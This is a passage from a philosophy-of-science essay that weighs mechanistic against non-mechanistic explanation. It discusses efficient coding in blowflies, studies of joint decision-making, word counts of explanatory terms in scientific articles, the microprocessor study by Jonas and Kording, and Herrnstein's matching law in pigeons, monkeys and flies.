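Burnston's evidence is weaker for networks that span the whole brain, which is the scale of most of Silberstein and Chemero's examples. He cites research by Senden and colleagues on the "rich club", a set of highly connected regions that also have many connections with one another. These regions had more influence on the rest of the network when people performed a task than when they rested. Burnston takes this to suggest that the rich club organises other regions for the task at hand, but he admits that the explanation is sketchy. The finding comes from patterns of activity over time, not from disabling the rich club and observing the effect.

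Bechtel replies to a different step of the argument. Critics often write as though taking a system apart means ignoring how its parts interact, but he points out that scientists frequently discover the interactions by taking it apart. Research on biological clocks, which Bechtel has studied at length, is a good example. In 1971 Ronald Konopka and Seymour Benzer reported mutant fruit flies with daily cycles of about 19 and 28 hours, and others with no cycle, and traced all of them to one gene. Biologists later found that the protein made from this gene builds up and eventually shuts the gene down. When the protein has broken down, the gene becomes active again. The daily rhythm comes from the loop, which researchers found by studying its parts. Bechtel also relies on dynamical models to work out whether such a loop will keep oscillating, and he gave a 2016 article on biological clocks the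 title *Mechanists must be holists too!*

In *Heuristics, Descriptions, and the Scope of Mechanistic Explanation*, Zednik treats decomposition and localisation as heuristics, or fallible methods of discovery, and rejects the premise that they define mechanistic explanation. He argues that researchers who give them up can find mechanisms in other ways. One of his cases is how the worm *C. elegans* finds food by sweeping its head from side to side as it follows a chemical trail. Biologists have mapped its 302 neurons and roughly 7,000 connections, but the map does not show which of them produce this behaviour. Eduardo Izquierdo and Shawn Lockery simulated a worm with a few sensory and motor neurons, and used an algorithm modelled on evolution to find connection strengths that made it follow the trail. A related study used graph-theoretic measures to help find a possible mechanism, so the mathematics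 that Silberstein and Chemero offer as an alternative to mechanistic explanation can also contribute to it.

Zednik's distinction answers part of the argument, because researchers need not begin by assigning operations to parts. But the worm research succeeds as mechanistic explanation because it ends with proposals about what particular neurons do. If mechanists stopped requiring even that, Silberstein could fairly complain that their view was no longer distinctive.

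### What remains of the argument

The argument does refute atomism. This matters in practice because neuroscientists have often assigned a single function to each brain region. Burnston cites a review in which the average region of the cortex was involved in at least nine types of task, so a psychologist who finds activity in a region during aggression cannot assume that the region is doing the same thing as it did during a memory test.

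But the argument does not show that any particular system lacks a mechanistic explanation. A system can be strongly interactive, nonlinear and sensitive to context and still have parts with identifiable roles. Burnston doesn't claim that every system can be decomposed, so the question has to be settled case by case. His version is also not trivial, because it could turn out to be false. If disabling any region of a mouse's cortex at any moment had produced the same impairment, the experiment would have given no reason to assign ALM its own role. Some earlier neuroscientists thought much of the cortex was like this.

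Weiskopf (2020), in *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints*, takes a position between the two camps. He agrees with the critics that the brain's overlapping networks often do not behave like typical mechanisms, and doubts that psychology and neuroscience will fit together as mechanists hoped. But he denies that this counts against a realistic interpretation of either science's models. A psychological model could describe something real even if its components do not correspond one to one with brain regions, much as the modes of the pendulums are real although neither mode belongs to a single pendulum.

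Critics of mechanism can also fall back on different explananda. They may grant that mechanisms explain how a brain stores a memory, but claim that network properties explain why its memories survive the loss of many cells. Burnston replies that this assumes each explanandum gets its own kind of explanation. On an integrative view, understanding even a single explanandum, such as robustness, requires both the network and the roles of its parts. He is right that the critics need to argue for their assumption, but the integrative view needs an argument too. Some explananda, such as why many systems with very different parts behave alike, are plausible candidates for explanations that ignore the parts.

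### Explanations that seem to need no causes

Some philosophers go further and argue that certain explanations do not explain by citing causes. If they are right, these explanations would be non-mechanistic in a stronger sense than those that cite a cause but leave out how it produces its effect.

Philippe Huneman introduced the term "topological explanation" in 2010 for explanations that derive a system's behaviour from the pattern of its connections. He was particularly interested in robustness. In many food webs, most species have few links to others, while a few species, the hubs, have many. If five species out of a hundred are hubs, a random extinction will spare the hubs 19 times out of 20, and the web will usually survive with little damage. The same reasoning applies to the internet and to networks of proteins, whatever the links consist of.

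Marc Lange's "distinctively mathematical" explanations rely on mathematical necessity. In one of his examples, a mother tries to divide 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, but fails because 23 is not divisible by three. Someone could describe the causes of her movements in detail, but no other movements would have worked, even under different laws of physics. According to Lange, the explanation succeeds by showing that the result was more inevitable than ordinary causal laws could make it.

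Robert Batterman and Collin Rice defend "minimal models", which leave out or misdescribe nearly all the details of the systems they apply to. One such model represents a fluid as particles that hop along a hexagonal grid and bounce off one another according to a few rules. No real fluid is like this, but when a computer averages over many particles, the flow through a pipe looks realistic, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. Batterman and Rice argue that the explanation of real flow comes from a mathematical demonstration that the other details make no difference at large scales, and not merely from the features the model shares with real fluids. Lauren Ross gives an account of this kind for why different nerve cells fire alike.

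Mazviita Chirimuuta brought the debate back to neuroscience with efficient-coding explanations, which account for a neuron's response by showing that it transmits information efficiently. Simon Laughlin's 1981 study of the blowfly is a simple example. Certain cells behind the fly's eye signal contrast, meaning how much brighter or darker something is than its background. Their limited range of responses has to cover every contrast the fly might see.

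Suppose that such a cell has only four distinguishable levels of response. If each level covers an equal range of contrasts, and middling contrasts are much more common than extreme ones, the cell might use its four levels 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The average information in a response, in bits, is

*H* = −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is how often the cell uses level *i*. Here *H* is about 1.47 bits. The maximum is 2 bits, which the cell reaches if it uses each level 25% of the time. To achieve this, it should make fine distinctions among common contrasts and coarse ones among rare contrasts. For a cell with a continuous range of responses, the best response to a given contrast is proportional to the share of contrasts in the environment that fall below it. Laughlin measured contrasts in natural surroundings, worked out the ideal curve,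 and found that it closely matched the responses he recorded from the cells. The explanation of the curve's shape doesn't mention ion channels or the connections between cells.

### Which way the explanation runs

The most serious objection to non-causal explanation is a new version of the problem of the flagpole and its shadow. Mathematical relations hold in both directions, but explanations usually do not. Craver and Mark Povich pressed this point against Lange in 2017. If the mother had divided her strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, it would follow mathematically that she did not have 23. But her success would not explain why she did not have 23, which might depend on how many she had bought.

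Lange replied that the question determines the direction of explanation. When we ask why the mother failed, we treat the number of strawberries and the number of children as part of her task. In the reversed case, the equal division is not part of any task that would determine how many strawberries she had. This reply handles the example, but it means that the mathematics alone does not determine what explains what. We also need our ordinary understanding of causes to tell which facts set up the situation and which depend on them. For example, we know that giving her one more strawberry would let her succeed, but that nothing she does with the strawberries changes how many she started with.

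Topological explanations need the same supplement. An epidemiologist can predict how fast a disease will spread from the average path length in a network of contacts, or estimate the path length from the speed of the spread. Only the first inference is explanatory. Interventions show the difference, since removing shortcuts from the network slows the disease, but slowing the disease with a drug does not change who meets whom. Lange himself raised a related problem for Batterman and Rice. If a grid model explains a real fluid because the differences between them don't affect the flow, it is hard to see why the fluid does not equally explain the model.

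A biologist who assumed that the blowfly's cells code efficiently could usefully reverse the inference, recording the cells' responses to work out which contrasts are common in the woodland where the fly lives. Yet the cells clearly do not explain the woodland. Chirimuuta could answer that the cells have a task and the woodland does not, but that leaves open why the cells are good at their task. An efficient curve would benefit the fly, but the benefit does not by itself explain why the fly has one. Natural selection or some process of adjustment during the fly's life has to connect the benefit to the curve, and both are causes.

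Later experiments provide evidence of such a process in another kind of cell. In 2000 Naama Brenner, William Bialek and Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck showed moving patterns to a fly and recorded from a neuron that responds to motion. When they changed the range of speeds, the neuron rescaled its responses to suit the new range. This gives the explanation a causal direction, from the statistics of what the fly sees to the neuron's coding, without describing the parts that do the rescaling. Efficient coding is therefore a better example of an explanation without a mechanism than of one without causes.

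## Studies of what scientists accept as an explanation

Scientists publish explanations like Laughlin's, and pluralists count this in their favour. If researchers accept an explanation that describes no mechanism, a philosopher who denies that it explains anything seems to be correcting the experts. This argument depends on evidence about what scientists accept, and on the assumption that they are right to accept it. Philosophers have mostly used examples they picked themselves as evidence, but there are also some more systematic studies.

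### One experiment, three analyses

Abney, Dale and colleagues (2014), in *Joint perceptual decision-making*, complain that people often describe explanatory pluralism in the abstract but rarely apply it to a concrete case. They apply it to a 2010 experiment by Bahrami and colleagues. Two people in a dark room, each with a screen, saw the same two displays for 85 milliseconds each. Both displays contained six striped patches, and one patch in one display had slightly higher contrast. Each person pressed a button to show which display had the odd patch. If they disagreed, they talked for as long as they liked and gave a joint answer.

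People whose choices change more steeply with contrast are more sensitive observers. The researchers divided each pair's sensitivity by that of its better member to get the "collective benefit", which is above 1 if the pair is more sensitive than its better member. *Conversation, Coupling and Complexity* (Fusaroli, Abney and colleagues, 2013) reports that the collective benefit averaged 1.18 in the 16 Danish-speaking pairs whose conversations researchers later analysed, and was above 1 in 13 of them.

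Bahrami's team compared four models of how a pair might reach its decisions. The partners could toss a coin when they disagreed, follow the better observer, share their confidence, or share everything they had seen. The confidence model fitted best. Suppose that each person's impression of the contrast is the true value plus random noise with standard deviation σ, and let the person's sensitivity *s* be 1/σ. Each person reports the impression divided by σ, and the pair adds the two reports. The noise in each report then has a variance of 1, so the noise in the sum has a variance of 2, and the pair's sensitivity is

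*s*<sub>pair</sub> = (*s*<sub>1</sub> + *s*<sub>2</sub>) / √2

Under the confidence model, two equally sensitive observers do about 1.41 times as well together as either does alone. But if one has a sensitivity of 1 and the other 0.3, the pair's sensitivity is 0.92, so the more sensitive observer would do better alone. Working together helps that observer only if the partner is more than about 41% as sensitive. Partners who shared everything would reach a sensitivity of √(*s*<sub>1</sub>² + *s*<sub>2</sub>²), which is never worse than the better one alone. In the experiment, pairs with very different abilities did not benefit from collaborating, as the model implies.

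The model specifies what information the partners exchange but not how they exchange it. For *Coming to Terms* (2012), Riccardo Fusaroli's group transcribed the conversations and found 35 types of expression for confidence, such as "I think I saw something". Pairs that settled on a shared set of these expressions benefited more. This makes sense, because it is hard to tell whether someone who is "almost sure" is more confident than someone who "thinks so". Copying each other's words in general did not help, and Abney and colleagues report that it was associated with worse performance.

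The acoustic analysis ignored words altogether. Fusaroli and colleagues recorded only when each person started and stopped making sound. They counted these starts and stops in successive windows of length *T* and calculated

*A*(*T*) = ⟨(*N*<sub>*j*+1</sub> − *N*<sub>*j*</sub>)²⟩ / 2⟨*N*<sub>*j*</sub>⟩

where *N*<sub>*j*</sub> is the count in window *j* and the angle brackets stand for averages. If the events occur at random at a constant rate, *A*(*T*) is about 1 however long the windows are. If they come in clusters, and the clusters themselves cluster, *A*(*T*) grows with *T*. In 11 of the 16 pairs, the partners' degrees of clustering rose and fell together from one conversation to the next. People who had never spoken to each other showed no such match on average, so the task alone did not produce it. The closer the match, the greater the collective benefit (*r* = .61). With 16 pairs,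 though, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about .16 to .85, and another measure of matching, which used the distribution of the intervals between starts and stops, did not predict performance.

Abney and colleagues consider the three levels interdependent. The decision model shows what the partners' talk has to accomplish, and the talk consists of patterns of sound. But they think a further approach is justified only if it accounts for something the others miss, and they treat approaches that provide largely the same information as competitors. They recommend statistical comparisons and experiments to check this, but their article includes neither. Getting on well might lead a pair to converge in both vocabulary and rhythm and also to decide better, in which case the two correlations would not be separate contributions.

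Fusaroli and Tylén (2015), in *Investigating Conversational Dynamics*, used the same 16 pairs to compare alignment, in which partners repeat each other's words, pitch and pauses, with what they call synergy, meaning routines that span both partners. In one pair's routine, for example, whoever had seen something said where it was and the other decided. With all the measures included, synergy accounted for about 65% of the variation in collective benefit, after adjustment for the number of measures. Alignment accounted for about 30%, which was not statistically significant, and adding it to synergy did not improve the predictions. The alignment approach therefore failed the test that Abney and colleagues proposed. However, the final step selected from 18 measures to fit only 16 pairs, which can easily produce a good fit by chance. The analysis also did not compare the decision, confidence and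 acoustic analyses with one another. Fusaroli and Tylén say that further experiments must establish whether the routines cause good coordination or result from it. *Quantitative Models of Human-Human Conversational Grounding Processes* accepts their result against alignment but points out that the task was simpler than ordinary teamwork.

Other research suggests that confidence matters more than conversation. *Does interaction matter* cites a finding that two people can do better than one without interacting, if the more confident answer is always adopted. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reports that pairs do worse than individuals when confidence is a misleading guide. If a simple rule can replace the conversation, shared expressions probably help because they let people compare their confidence. The study of confidence talk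 would then supply the details of one step in the decision model, and the two would form one account. Nobody has yet shown where the acoustic result fits in that account.

The case therefore supports integration more than it supports incongruent accounts. All three analyses use the same measure of success, while the approaches Longino compared often lack a shared one. The case is also a limited sample of scientific practice, since Fusaroli and Tylén co-wrote both the later analyses and the article that presents them as an example of pluralism.

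### What scientists write

Overton (2012), in *Explanation in Science*, collected a larger sample of 781 articles from one year of *Science*, about 1.6 million words. "Explain" and related words occurred in about half of the articles. These words were roughly as common as words for causes and evidence, more common than "theory" and "law", and less common than "model". Authors very often qualified or negated these words.

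Scientists also explain things without using the word. Overton used 25 random sentences containing "explain" to develop a general account of explanation, then tested it on 100 other random sentences and 25 random abstracts. By his account, at least a quarter of the sentences gave explanations. Another quarter were inferences to the best explanation, in which a researcher argues from data to whatever would best explain them. Every abstract made one or the other kind of claim.

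Overton sorted both what explains and what is explained into five categories: data, particular things, kinds, models and theories. He found at least one example of each of the 25 combinations. Some rested on causation, others on modelling, measurement or argument. This variety gives pluralists less support than it appears to, because Overton's account of explanation is very broad. He requires only that an explanation support reasoning about what would have been different in other circumstances, so an object can explain a measurement of that object. Kaplan and Craver would hardly count this as a rival to mechanistic explanation. Overton also expressly leaves aside what makes an explanation good, beyond observing that *Science* presents the articles it publishes as exemplars.

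Malaterre and Léonard (2023), in *Epistemic Markers in the Scientific Discourse*, analysed a much larger collection of 73,771 biological and biomedical articles. They grouped related words, such as "explain", "explanation" and "explanatory", and measured which groups tended to appear together in paragraphs. "Law" was almost absent. Words for models tended to appear with words for prediction, but not noticeably with words for explanation or understanding. In cancer research and cell biology, "explain" tended to appear with words like "possible", because authors were often suggesting explanations they could not yet confirm.

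"Mechanism" often occurred near "understand". When Malaterre and Léonard read the passages, they found that authors mostly wrote of mechanisms as things they needed to understand, and rarely as things that provided understanding. They consider this a different role from the one mechanist philosophers describe. But a mechanist can easily reply that a doctor who writes that the mechanism of a disease is poorly understood usually means that nobody can yet explain the disease. On that reading, the biomedical researchers are looking for exactly what mechanists say they should look for.

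The association between models and prediction is also hard to interpret, because the prediction group included "expect" and the statistical term "predictor". Nor does the frequency of "mechanism" show whether a reviewer would have rejected an article that described no mechanism. Word counts are more useful for ruling out a general theory of explanation than for choosing between the remaining ones. They are evidence against the idea that biologists explain by citing laws. *Scientific Explanation and Natural Language* (2022), which analyses collections of written explanations, also concludes that explanations are not simply deductive or inductive arguments. Mechanists and pluralists already agree on both points.

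### What people find explanatory

Psychologists have tested people's judgements more directly. In a 2008 experiment, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation to rate. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching their point of view to consider what someone else knows. The bad one merely restated the finding, saying that people make mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants also read that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobes, which added nothing to either explanation.

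The 81 participants without training in neuroscience found explanations more satisfying when they included the irrelevant brain scans, and the difference was especially large for bad explanations. The 22 students on a neuroscience course also found explanations with the scans more satisfying. The 48 experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when irrelevant neuroscience was added. In 2024 Bennett and McLaughlin pooled 60 experiments on this effect and found that it was small but reliable, though it varied considerably between studies.

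Emily Hopkins and colleagues found in 2016 that people also preferred explanations in other sciences when the explanations included irrelevant information from a more fundamental science, such as chemistry in an explanation from biology. This is a problem for anyone who defends mechanistic explanation on the grounds that learning about a system's parts is satisfying, because people feel some of the same satisfaction when the parts are irrelevant. The finding doesn't count against explanations that cite mechanisms that do produce the behaviour.

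Even expert scientists can be biased towards explaining natural phenomena by their purpose. Deborah Kelemen and colleagues asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge statements such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Scientists who had to answer quickly accepted more of these mistaken explanations than those who had time to think. A pluralist who wants to rely on scientists' judgements should therefore use their considered ones.

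Surveys that ask researchers what they require of an explanation are scarce. The nearest thing is a 2014 study by Jonathan Waskan and colleagues, which asked lay people and scientists whether various cases counted as explanations. In both groups, the answers depended on whether the case made the phenomenon intelligible to anyone. These results matter for Craver's argument that explanations are things in the world and not representations of them. As Fensholt (2017) describes in *Against the Linguistic Strategy for the Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, Craver has defended this view by appealing to how people use the word "explain". Someone might say, for instance, that ice on the road explains a crash, whether or not anyone knows about the ice. An argument from usage also has to take Waskan's results into account.

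### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists may agree on an explanation that is wrong, and this is hard to check because nobody has a complete explanation of the brain. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording avoided this problem by applying neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a microprocessor used in early home computers and games consoles. Engineers know how its transistors form logic gates, how the gates form larger units such as registers (which hold numbers) and adders, and how these units carry out a program. Jonas and Kording simulated all 3,510 transistors while the chip ran three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as its behaviours.

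In one test they disabled each transistor in turn, much as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The remaining 385 affected only one or two of the games. Each of these performs a simple switching operation that one game happens to need at that point and another does not, but a researcher who did not know the chip might conclude that some of them were "Donkey Kong transistors".

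Jonas and Kording also looked for transistors that responded to the brightness of the picture, studied correlations between transistors, averaged the activity of whole regions, and used statistics to reduce the activity to a few patterns. They found plenty of structure, and some patterns corresponded to real features of the chip, such as its clock signal. But the results did not come close to the engineers' account of how the chip processes information, even though the researchers could record every transistor without error.

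The disabling test shows a weakness in Craver's mutual manipulability test for the parts of a mechanism. A transistor could easily pass Craver's test if disabling it stops Donkey Kong and running Donkey Kong changes the transistor's activity. The transistor is part of the mechanism that runs the game, but Craver's test doesn't identify which operation the transistor performs, and mechanists require that too.

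The study shows that methods scientists generally accept can produce publishable results about a system while missing how it works. It is sometimes cited as evidence that mechanistic explanation fails for complex systems, but the chip has an excellent mechanistic explanation, and Jonas and Kording judged the methods by that standard. The study doesn't favour non-mechanistic explanation either, since the correlations and statistical patterns did no better than disabling transistors. It also leaves out much of what good neuroscientists do. They would use the first results to form a hypothesis about a circuit, design a task to test it, and try again, as Wu and colleagues did with the mouse cortex. Brains also differ from chips in ways that might make some methods work better on brains.

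### From acceptance to quality

These findings show that scientists' acceptance of an explanation does not guarantee that it is good, but pluralists can still give that acceptance some weight. Their argument is naturalist, meaning that it treats the philosophy of science as continuous with science. Philosophers have no independent source of knowledge about what makes an explanation good, so they learn it from successful sciences. When they have tried to set the standard in advance, they have often got it wrong. Hempel's demand for laws would have excluded most of molecular biology, and mechanists rejected it largely for that reason. If the demand for mechanisms excludes much of what successful behavioural scientists count as explanation, mechanists should treat this as evidence against their standard.

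The mechanists' best reply is that scientists often accept something as a step towards an explanation. Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver developed this reply in 2011 for functional analysis, in which psychologists explain a capacity by decomposing it into simpler ones. They argued that these analyses are mechanism sketches, which become full mechanistic explanations when researchers fill in the structures that perform the functions. On this view, psychologists are right to accept functional analyses, but only as sketches. Craver has also warned that filler terms such as "process", "encode" and "represent" can make a gap look filled.

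The confidence model fits this description fairly well. The term "sharing confidence" covers whatever happens in two brains and a conversation. *Interpersonal alignment of neural evidence accumulation to social exchange of confidence* reports that plausible neural mechanisms for how people align their beliefs are still lacking and sets out to find one, so the researchers evidently considered the model's explanation incomplete.

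Pluralists can answer that wanting to know more does not make the existing explanation a sketch. If mechanists call every accepted explanation without a mechanism a sketch, no evidence from practice could count against them. They need a way to tell an incomplete explanation from a complete one that leaves out irrelevant details. The obvious test is whether the missing details would change the answer to the question. Zamecnik's diagram of protein synthesis was a sketch because it lacked the step biologists wanted to explain, the ordering of the amino acids. By contrast, according to the confidence model, a pair with very unequal eyesight does worse than its better member because the partners compare confidence without allowing for how reliable each of them is. Different neural mechanisms could produce that comparison, and the result would be the same.

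This answer works for that question, but Piccinini and Craver are right that an explanation that leaves out the mechanism can still depend on there being a suitable one. If neuroscientists found that nothing in the brain tracks how reliable a person's impressions are, we would have good reason to doubt the model, however well it fitted the decisions.

Pluralists also do better to study why scientists give up explanations than which ones they publish. A researcher may accept an explanation because it is fashionable or mentions the brain, but has to give reasons for withdrawing it. For example, researchers had a plausible mechanism linking the serotonin transporter gene to depression, but many gave up this explanation when larger samples did not show the association.

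## Standards for judging an explanation that names no mechanism

Pluralists who drop the demand for mechanisms need other tests, or anything could count as an explanation. An astrologer might say that a boy hits people because he is an Aries, without describing how the stars affect his behaviour. A mechanist can reject this explanation for that omission alone, but a pluralist needs another reason.

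At least six standards exclude bad explanations without requiring a mechanism. They concern the relation between the explanandum (what is being explained) and the explanans (what explains it).

| Standard | What it requires | What it excludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intervention | Correct answers about what would happen if someone changed the factors in the explanans | The boy's star sign, since being born a month later would not have made him gentler |
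| Stability | A relation that holds across a reasonable range of conditions | A pattern that disappears when someone moves the cage |
| Novel prediction | Correct results in cases that nobody used to build the explanation | An equation that gains a new term after every experiment |
| Direction | An explanandum that depends on the explanans, not the reverse | Deriving a flagpole's height from its shadow |
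| Level | The details that make a difference to the explanandum, and few others | An account of a city's crime rate that lists what each burglar had for breakfast |
| Generality | One explanation for many cases | A separate rule for every animal |

Some of these standards are stricter than others. An explanation that gets the direction wrong has failed, but one that covers only pigeons may still explain pigeons' behaviour well.

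### Herrnstein's pigeons

The matching law is a useful test case because it is one of the best-known quantitative rules in the study of behaviour and describes no mechanism at all. It states that an animal with two sources of reward divides its behaviour between them in proportion to the rewards it gets from each:

*B*<sub>1</sub> / (*B*<sub>1</sub> + *B*<sub>2</sub>) = *R*<sub>1</sub> / (*R*<sub>1</sub> + *R*<sub>2</sub>)

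For a pigeon with two keys, *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> are the rates at which it pecks each key, and *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> are the rates at which it earns food from each. If the left key yields 40 rewards an hour and the right key 20, the pigeon should give the left key 40/60, or two thirds, of its pecks.

The law comes from Herrnstein's 1961 experiment with three hungry pigeons, described in *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response*. The pigeons pecked at two keys, and each reward was four seconds' access to grain. Each key had its own timer, which made a reward available after an interval that varied around a set average. The next peck on that key then earned the reward. Psychologists call this a variable-interval schedule. Herrnstein chose the averages so that the two keys together always offered 40 rewards an hour. He divided these equally between the keys, split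 them two to one or five to one, or assigned them all to one key. He also added a changeover delay, so that no peck could earn food for a second and a half after a pigeon switched keys.

In the last five sessions of each condition, a key's share of the pecks differed from its share of the rewards by at most about 8%. The sample was small, with three pigeons, and one of them experienced only the equal and two-to-one divisions. But each bird worked for at least 128 sessions of about an hour and a half, so the individual results are quite reliable.

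The match depended on the changeover delay. Without it, two pigeons that got about 66% of their rewards from one key gave it only 50% and 56% of their pecks. Herrnstein suggested that the first peck after a switch then sometimes produced food, which rewarded switching. Frequent switching would then have made the pecks on the two keys more equal.

Baum (1974), in *On two types of deviation from the matching law*, gives a more flexible equation for such cases:

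log(*B*<sub>1</sub>/*B*<sub>2</sub>) = *a* log(*R*<sub>1</sub>/*R*<sub>2</sub>) + log *c*

If *a* and *c* are both 1, this is the original law. If *a* is below 1, the animal responds less strongly to the difference in rewards than the law predicts, which researchers call undermatching. With *a* = 0.8, *c* = 1 and rewards in a ratio of two to one, the richer key gets 63.5% of the pecks instead of 66.7%. If *c* differs from 1, the animal has a constant bias towards one option. With the same rewards, a pigeon with *a* = 1 and *c* = 1.5 in favour of the richer key would give that key 75% of its pecks.

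Undermatching is common, and its extent varies widely. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* reports this variation in mice and monkeys and lists three possible causes: animals may fail to notice which option is better, credit the wrong choice with a reward, or choose too randomly. But undermatching can also result from a sensible strategy. *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy* studies monkeys whose reward rates changed without warning, and attributes their deviations from matching to learning over several timescales at once.

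### What the law explains

Suppose someone slows the timer on the left key so that it offers 20 rewards an hour instead of 40. The law implies that the pigeon's share of pecks on that key will fall from two thirds to a half. Herrnstein made changes of this kind and got roughly the results the law predicts, so the law meets the intervention standard, at least for birds in his apparatus.

The equation can be used to calculate the pecks from the rewards or the rewards from the pecks, much as with the flagpole and its shadow. The schedule determines which depends on which. Suppose the timer on the left key makes a reward available every 90 seconds on average and restarts once the pigeon has collected it, and the pigeon pecks that key at random moments about once every two seconds. The pigeon then takes about two seconds to collect each available reward, so it gets one every 92 seconds, or 39.1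 an hour. If it pecks half as often, it still gets 38.3 an hour, only 2% fewer, whereas changing the timer has a large effect on the pecks.

The dependence is different if every peck on either key has a one-in-fifty chance of producing food. A pigeon that gives the left key 70% of its pecks will then get about 70% of its food there. The equation holds for any division of pecks, so it doesn't explain why the pigeon chose the division it did. The same formula can therefore explain the pigeon's choice on one schedule and fail to explain it on another, and the two cases can't be told apart by how well the formula fits the data.

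The law is less stable than its name suggests. Kubanek and Snyder (2015), in *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff*, point out that researchers consistently find strict matching on variable-interval schedules, where it is a good strategy because a neglected option may have a reward waiting. Researchers often add a changeover delay too. These conditions do not make the law false, but an explanation that relies on it should state them.

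Kubanek and Snyder's own experiment is a good test of a novel prediction, because it omitted both the variable-interval schedule and the delay. Two monkeys chose between targets that delivered different amounts of liquid, in average ratios of 1.5 to 1 or 3 to 1. The richer side changed every 7 to 17 trials. The monkeys would have earned more liquid by choosing the richer target more often than the law predicts, but their choices stayed close to the law. At 1.5 to 1, the law predicts 60%, and they chose the richer target on 60.0% and 61.6% of trials. At 3 to 1, it predicts 75%, and they did so on 73.5% and 71.9%. The predictions have no adjustable numbers, so the monkeys' choices could easily have refuted them.

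Baum's equation is harder to refute because researchers usually choose *a* and *c* to fit the results, and in the extreme case nothing could refute the law. Killeen (1972), in *The matching law*, distinguishes the law as a generalisation that experiments can disprove from its use within a system of equations that defines how much a reward is worth. Suppose that a pigeon gets wheat from one key and hemp seed from the other at equal rates, and gives the wheat key 60% of its pecks. A researcher could conclude that wheat is worth 1.5 times as much as hemp to this bird. This restores matching but explains nothing, since any division of pecks would have produced some such number. The number becomes useful if the researcher applies it to a new schedule, because the resulting prediction could fail. If wheat now arrives half as often as hemp, the wheat key's overall value is 0.75 times the hemp key's,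 and the wheat key should get about 43% of the pecks.

The law also has consequences for a single action. Suppose that everything an animal does in an hour adds up to a fixed total *k*, and that matching applies to all of it. If the action earns rewards at the rate *R* and everything else earns them at the rate *R*<sub>e</sub>, then

*B* = *kR* / (*R* + *R*<sub>e</sub>)

If *k* is 3,000 pecks an hour, *R* is 40 and *R*<sub>e</sub> is 20, the pigeon pecks 2,000 times an hour. If the other rewards, *R*<sub>e</sub>, increase to 80, it pecks only 1,000 times an hour, although pecking earns as much as before. McDowell (1982) describes this as the difference between a rich environment and a barren one. It suggests that a teacher could reduce the boy's hitting in the playground by making other activities more rewarding, even if hitting still got him the swing.

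Herrnstein's original explanation of matching lacked this feature. In 1961 he proposed that pecking on each key is simply proportional to the rewards on that key, whatever happens on the other. This rule produces matching, but it also implies that pecking on a single key should rise in a straight line with the reward rate, and he acknowledged that earlier experiments had found curves that flattened out. The later equation gives such a curve. It also accounts for the nearly straight lines in his own experiment, because he held the total number of rewards constant, which kept the denominator fixed. Both rules fit his two-key data, but they give different predictions for changing the rewards on only one key, and testing those predictions requires no knowledge of the pigeon's brain.

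The law gives the right level of detail for explaining proportions over many choices. Listing the exact times at which the left key delivered a reward would add nothing if a different list with the same average rate would have led to the same proportion. Saying only that the left key yields more reward would be too vague to explain why the pigeon gives it two thirds of its pecks rather than three quarters. But the law does not explain a single peck or the order of pecks, since a pigeon could reach two thirds by repeating left, left, right or by pecking left for 40 minutes and then right for 20.

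As for generality, researchers have found matching in monkeys, mice and honeybees as well as pigeons. In *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*, Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023) report it in fruit flies. They let 18 flies choose repeatedly between two odours, and rewarded some choices by activating the flies' sugar-sensing nerve cells with light. The flies approximately matched, with slight undermatching. When the rewards changed, the flies took 15 to 20 trials to settle into a new pattern, a transition the law does not explain.

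### Why animals match at all

The matching law doesn't explain why it is true. One possible explanation is that matching is beneficial. In *Matching provides efficient decisions*, Kubanek (2024) simulated 9,000 situations with between two and ten options. A decision-maker that assessed each option once and then matched got about 90% of the greatest possible gain on average, while one that tried to maximise its gain needed at least 16 assessments to do as well. This explains matching without naming a mechanism but, like efficient coding in the blowfly, it leaves open how the benefit comes to shape what the animal does.

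Another answer describes how the brain produces matching. Rajagopalan and colleagues studied the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain that learns about odours. They propose that its connections change according to the difference between the reward a fly gets and the reward it expects. Yonatan Loewenstein and Sebastian Seung had already proved that learning rules of this general type lead to matching. Roughly, the connections stop changing only when each option yields the expected reward per choice, which requires the two options to yield the same amount:

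*R*<sub>1</sub> / *B*<sub>1</sub> = *R*<sub>2</sub> / *B*<sub>2</sub>

This is the matching law in another form. The pigeon that earns 40 rewards for 2,000 pecks on one key and 20 rewards for 1,000 pecks on the other gets one reward for every 50 pecks on either key.

To test their proposal, Rajagopalan and colleagues rewarded some flies by activating dopamine neurons directly, intending to produce the same signal whether or not the fly expected a reward and so prevent the comparison. Their model implied that these flies would choose an odour only about 75% of the time even if it was always rewarded, and would show no preference between odours rewarded with probabilities of 80% and 20%. The flies behaved very much like this. The matching law gives no reason to expect such an effect from changing how a reward reaches the brain. A mechanistic explanation can therefore answer questions about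 interventions that the law cannot, although the law still correctly describes how flies with ordinary rewards respond to a change in reward rates.

### Longino's social standards

Researchers can apply the six standards carelessly, or agree on an assumption that none of them has examined. Longino therefore adds standards for scientific communities. Her *How Values Can Be Good for Science* starts from the gap between data and hypotheses, which researchers fill with assumptions they often don't notice. For example, people with high levels of a hormone may behave more aggressively. To treat this as evidence that the hormone causes aggression, researchers must assume that hormones control such behaviour and do not merely result from it. Longino thinks that criticism from people with different assumptions is the best way to expose the assumptions researchers have missed.

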